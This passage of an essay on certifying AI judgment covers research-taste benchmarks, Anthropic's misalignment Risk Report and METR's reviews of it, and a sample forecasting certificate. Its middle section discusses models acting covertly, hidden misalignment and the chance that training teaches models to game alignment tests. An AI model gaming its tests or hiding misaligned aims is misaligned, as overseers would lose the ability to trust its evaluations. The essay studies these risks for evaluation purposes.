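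One miss on an event given a 5% chance would be weak evidence of bad judgment, because such events should happen one time in twenty. Repeated misses in the same direction are stronger evidence, but they aren't independent, since faster AI progress than expected can spoil many forecasts at once. Alexander notes that some experts don't think there is a problem. Still, AI specialists have sometimes predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters, which suggests that skill at ordinary questions does not fully carry over to AI. A certificate based on forecasts of elections and interest rates should exclude forecasts of AI progress until someone has tested those separately.

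Part of the difficulty may be that past trends are a poor guide when the trend changes. If a capability has been doubling every 14 months, a careful forecaster would expect it to grow by about 64% over the next ten months. If it starts doubling every three months instead, it will grow tenfold in that time. A new test of AI research found such a change.

### Scoring research judgment by results

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures one part of what researchers call taste, the ability to choose good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. AI models worked on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data. They proposed experiments but could not write code. The same second AI system ran every experiment and reported the results, so a model could not gain by being a better programmer. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful chip.

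The score is a ratio of computing time. If a human expert needs 40 hours to reach a result and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt as the baseline. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because results varied greatly between the eight problems. The leading models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

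The choice of score affects the conclusion. When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored computing time and compared only the final results, progress doubled at a steady rate, every 14.6 months. A certificate that reported only one of these measures could make the same models' progress look either accelerating or steady, depending on the measure.

TasteVal's problems also come with a quick and reliable measure of success, which real research often lacks. The researchers withheld that measure from two models on four of the problems. The multiplier of the stronger model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the weaker model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four problems, the drops were not statistically significant, and the comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because the human experts had worked with the measure.

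A record of how the models worked provides information that the scores don't. The strongest human experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real. Skipping this check matters little when a good scoring program catches false improvements, but it could do serious harm in a project without one. None of the 540 AI solutions that the researchers classified contained a newly invented component, though neither did any of the human ones.

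Where no measure of success exists, testers often use agreement with experts instead. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark checks whether models prefer the same research proposals as experienced AI safety researchers. This allows testing on ideas that nobody has tried yet, but a model that shares the experts' mistakes will score well. Such tests can also contain simple shortcuts. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a pilot test of taste with 250 pairs of items, a program that always chose the first item agreed with the experts 95.6% of the time.

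### Agreeing with a verdict but not with its grounds

Some judgments are about disasters that have not happened, and nobody wants to wait for an outcome to score them. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's own models was low. Misalignment here means models acting on aims their developers did not intend. The report breaks its argument into separate claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm.

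In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

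A record of the verdicts alone would show agreement. But the grounds matter because they determine how long the verdict will hold. If a model is safe because its developer has trained it well and watches it closely, a more capable successor might be safe for the same reason. But if it is safe because it isn't capable enough to do great harm, each improvement reduces the safety margin. One of Anthropic's supporting claims relies on experience with its earlier models, so it extends a track record across model updates. Anthropic lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

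Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. A later METR team had much more access when it examined the section on AI that automates research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had judged that an earlier report did not adequately support its conclusion of very low risk.

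Outsiders can check these assessments only in part. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Readers have to trust METR's judgment, but they can't base that trust on a track record because no catastrophe has tested that judgment. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that safety standards can't develop on the basis of opaque judgment. She points out that when a company reports good results on alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game the tests.

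### When accuracy is enough

One view is that a certificate should rest on accuracy alone. Astral Codex Ten suggests certifying whichever method predicts best on forecasting benchmarks, then letting AI systems use it to form opinions on disputed questions. Anyone can check a score, and scoring accuracy avoids the weaknesses of grading written reasons, such as rewarding length.

The case for relying on accuracy alone is convincing when results arrive quickly and mistakes do little harm. A shop that forecasts tomorrow's demand for bread will know within a week if its system has stopped working, and will have lost only some bread, so it doesn't need to know why the forecasts were good. The case is much weaker for disputed political opinions, because many of them concern causes and distant effects that no benchmark has scored.

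We also learn little about rare disasters from accuracy. Suppose an AI system judges each of 200 dams safe every year for ten years, and none fails. It has made 2,000 correct judgments. But if one dam in 10,000 fails in a typical year, a program that always reported "safe" would have an 82% chance of the same perfect record. When there are no failures in n cases, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n, here 3 in 2,000. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 dam-years without a failure, or 150 years for these dams.

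An engineer who can examine what the system bases its judgments on doesn't have to wait that long. She can feed it readings from a simulated leak and see whether its judgment changes, as in the altered-input tests of other AI systems. She can also give it recorded readings from dams that failed, provided they were not in its training data. Passing doesn't prove safety, because a simulated leak may differ from a real one. But a system whose judgment doesn't change for any leak has failed, however many years have passed without an incident.

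Reading the system's explanations would be a poorer substitute, because they may not describe how it reached its judgment. The strongest argument for checking reasons in such cases therefore supports testing them.

### A certificate for one narrow use

The following example certificate uses invented figures. It covers a system that warns a retailer about late deliveries so that the retailer can order extra stock from a local warehouse.

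| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Version 3.2, with its language model, prompts and data feeds listed by version |
| Question | Will a sea shipment from one of 40 regular suppliers arrive more than seven days late? |
| Time horizon | Two to eight weeks before the due date |
| Test | 1,200 shipments from March to August 2026, with forecasts recorded in advance |
| Source of answers | Warehouse arrival logs |
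| Baseline | Each supplier's rate of late deliveries over the previous 12 months |
| Brier score | 0.126, against 0.150 for the baseline |
| Advantage | 0.024 (95% interval 0.012 to 0.036) |
| Altered-input test | Advantage falls to 0.004 without the shipping companies' own arrival estimates |
| Users | One retailer |
| Not covered | New suppliers, air freight, port closures, effects of changing supplier |
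| Expiry | February 28, 2027, or any change to the model, prompts or data feeds |

The interval allows for shipments through the same port in the same month being late together. It would have been half as wide if the tester had treated all 1,200 shipments as independent. The altered-input test shows that most of the system's advantage comes from the shipping companies' estimates. The retailer can get those estimates whenever it needs them, so this dependence is no reason to reject the system. But the retailer should stop relying on the warnings if a company stops providing its estimates.

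The retailer can also keep scoring the system after the certificate is issued. It might suspend the system if it no longer beats the baseline over the latest 300 shipments. If the true advantage were still 0.024, bad luck alone would cause a suspension about 3% of the time. That risk is acceptable because a suspension only means going back to the suppliers' past averages for a few weeks.

No port closed during the test, so the record can't show how the system would respond to a strike. A single closure could delay all 40 suppliers at once and cost far more than an unnecessary order of extra stock. Before relying on the system's forecasts during a dispute at a port, the retailer should give it a made-up news report of a strike and check that its probabilities rise.
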